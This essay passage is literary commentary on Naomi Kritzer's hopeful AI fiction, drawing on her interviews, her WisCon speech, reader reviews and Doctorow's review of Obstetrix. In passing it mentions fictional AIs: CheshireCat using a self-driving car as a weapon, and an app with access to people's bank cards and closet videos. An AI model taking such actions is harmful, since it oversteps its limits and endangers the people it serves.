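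Finally, Kritzer saw great value in showing possibilities that look achievable. She cited David Brin's novel *The Postman*, in which survivors of a nuclear war begin to pull together around a revived postal service. She had read so many stories about nuclear apocalypse in the 1980s that they blended together, but she remembered Brin's much better than the rest, more than twenty years after last opening it. This suggests that hope can make a book more memorable, at least when most similar books are bleak.

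Earlier in the interview, Kritzer had said that people working together interest her more than people trying to destroy each other. Her story "The Year Without Sunshine" is an example. When she was at school in the 1980s, teachers would give her class an exercise about a fallout shelter that had supplies for twenty people but held forty, and the class had to decide whom to throw out. Much later, her friend Elsa Sjunneson told her how it felt to sit through this as a disabled student while everyone else assumed that disabled people would be thrown out. In Kritzer's story, the neighbours keep a disabled woman alive, and Kritzer refused to justify their effort by making the woman secretly indispensable. She also thinks cooperation is realistic, and pointed to Rebecca Solnit's book *A Paradise Built in Hell*, which describes how people in actual disasters tend to help each other.

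Two weeks later, in her guest of honour speech at the convention WisCon, Kritzer put the case in more political terms. Change is hard, she said, and it helps to have "a vision of a destination". She told the familiar story of a person throwing stranded starfish back into the sea one at a time, and then a true one about young puffins in Iceland's Westman Islands. The birds mistake the town's lights for the moon and get stuck there, so residents gather them up at night with flashlights and boxes and throw them off the cliffs towards the water. One rescuer would matter to each bird, but a whole town gets most of them out to sea. Kritzer mentioned neither the AI of 2015 nor Abelique, but the AI helped people one at a time, like the person with the starfish, while Abelique, with its phone tree, is closer to the puffin rescue.

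### Can readers misread a hopeful story?

Kritzer didn't say whether people also miss the point of hopeful stories, but characters in her own fiction do. The narrator of "Cat Pictures Please" loves a story about a kindly network mainly because everyone in it obeys the machine. In "Better Living Through Algorithms", a group of managers recommends Abelique as a way to get more work out of people, while the app tells those people that their jobs don't love them back.

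Real readers bring their own fears of AI to the story. Literature Frenzy enjoyed it but opened its 2025 review, *Better Living Through Algorithms by Naomi Kritzer*, with "Skynet is just around the corner." Broken Engines attributes such fears to habit, because so many books and films have taught people to expect thinking machines to be bad. These fears are mild, and a reader who finishes a friendly story a little wary of apps that film people's closets has arguably understood it.

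An admiring imitator would be a bigger problem. A company could read about Abelique, copy the questionnaires, the closet videos and the access to everyone's bank card, and replace the volunteers with recorded voices because volunteers are hard to manage. It could sincerely believe it had built the nice app from the story. Cautionary tales have the advantage of presenting the technology as bad. People who object to a product can now call it a "Torment Nexus" or "Skynet", but none of Kritzer's hopeful stories has supplied a similar term.

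Kritzer told Kourbeti that she learned to revise a story until its theme was "present but never spoken". This makes for better fiction, but it adds to the risk that readers will take away something else. Explicit warnings can fail too, as in the joke, where the novel has its message in the title.

So the claim that people misunderstand warnings isn't, by itself, an argument for hopeful stories. Her point about a destination is better, because a reader who understands "Better Living Through Algorithms" could start a drawing group on Saturday, while one who understands a warning knows only what to avoid. It is harder to tell whether stories change anything larger. In the WisCon speech, Kritzer compared the future Minneapolis of *Chaos on CatNet* with the real one. The bookshop she had rebuilt in the novel had reopened at a different address. The wrecked police station was still standing, with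 plans to turn it into a voter services centre, and she was depressed about the police.

In the same speech, she also hoped that warnings might persuade people to "at least refuse to buy an annual license" when some company launches the Torment Nexus in 2027. She had already written a book that is close to being a warning. *Obstetrix*, a thriller published in June 2026, is about an obstetrician kidnapped by a cult that needs someone to deliver its babies. She started thinking about it when the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, and wondered what states would do if all their obstetricians left, according to *Sci-fi writer Naomi Kritzer on a future without OBs* (Legerski, 2026).

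### Later remarks, and what she hasn't said about AI

The podcast interview of November 2025 adds little about the AI. Edelman (2025), in *Sample samsa with Naomi Kritzer on Episode 269 of Eating the Fantastic*, lists as topics her surprise at the success of "Cat Pictures Please" and writers' inability to know which of their stories will matter most to readers. He doesn't explain there how the story spread, but it probably helped that *Clarkesworld* is free to read online. Kritzer told Kourbeti that people could email an earlier story of hers, from another web magazine, to their friends, which they couldn't do with a print magazine.

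Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic whose work Kritzer admires, looked back at the first CatNet novel in Pluralistic's *Naomi Kritzer's "Obstetrix"* (2026), his review of *Obstetrix* on his own site. He describes an AI "trained on the impeccable vibes in a really solid groupchat" that becomes sentient and demands cat pictures, but he doesn't name CheshireCat. The line catches the mood of the book, though in the novel the AI puts the group chats together, so the good vibes are partly its own work. "Trained on" is Doctorow's wording, not Kritzer's, and is also used of today's language models.

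Kritzer's interviews and blog contain no known statement about chatbots, generative AI or the use of books as training data, though she also posts on Bluesky and may have commented on them there.

Kritzer has commented on self-driving cars, a present-day kind of AI that CheshireCat once used as a weapon. She told Kourbeti that they were still uncommon and "not really very safe", although ten years earlier everybody had been convinced they would be everywhere within a decade. She was right that they were uncommon, since most American cities had none, but her remark about safety was already doubtful. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling driverless rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and its crash data showed fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause. It has since expanded to more cities.
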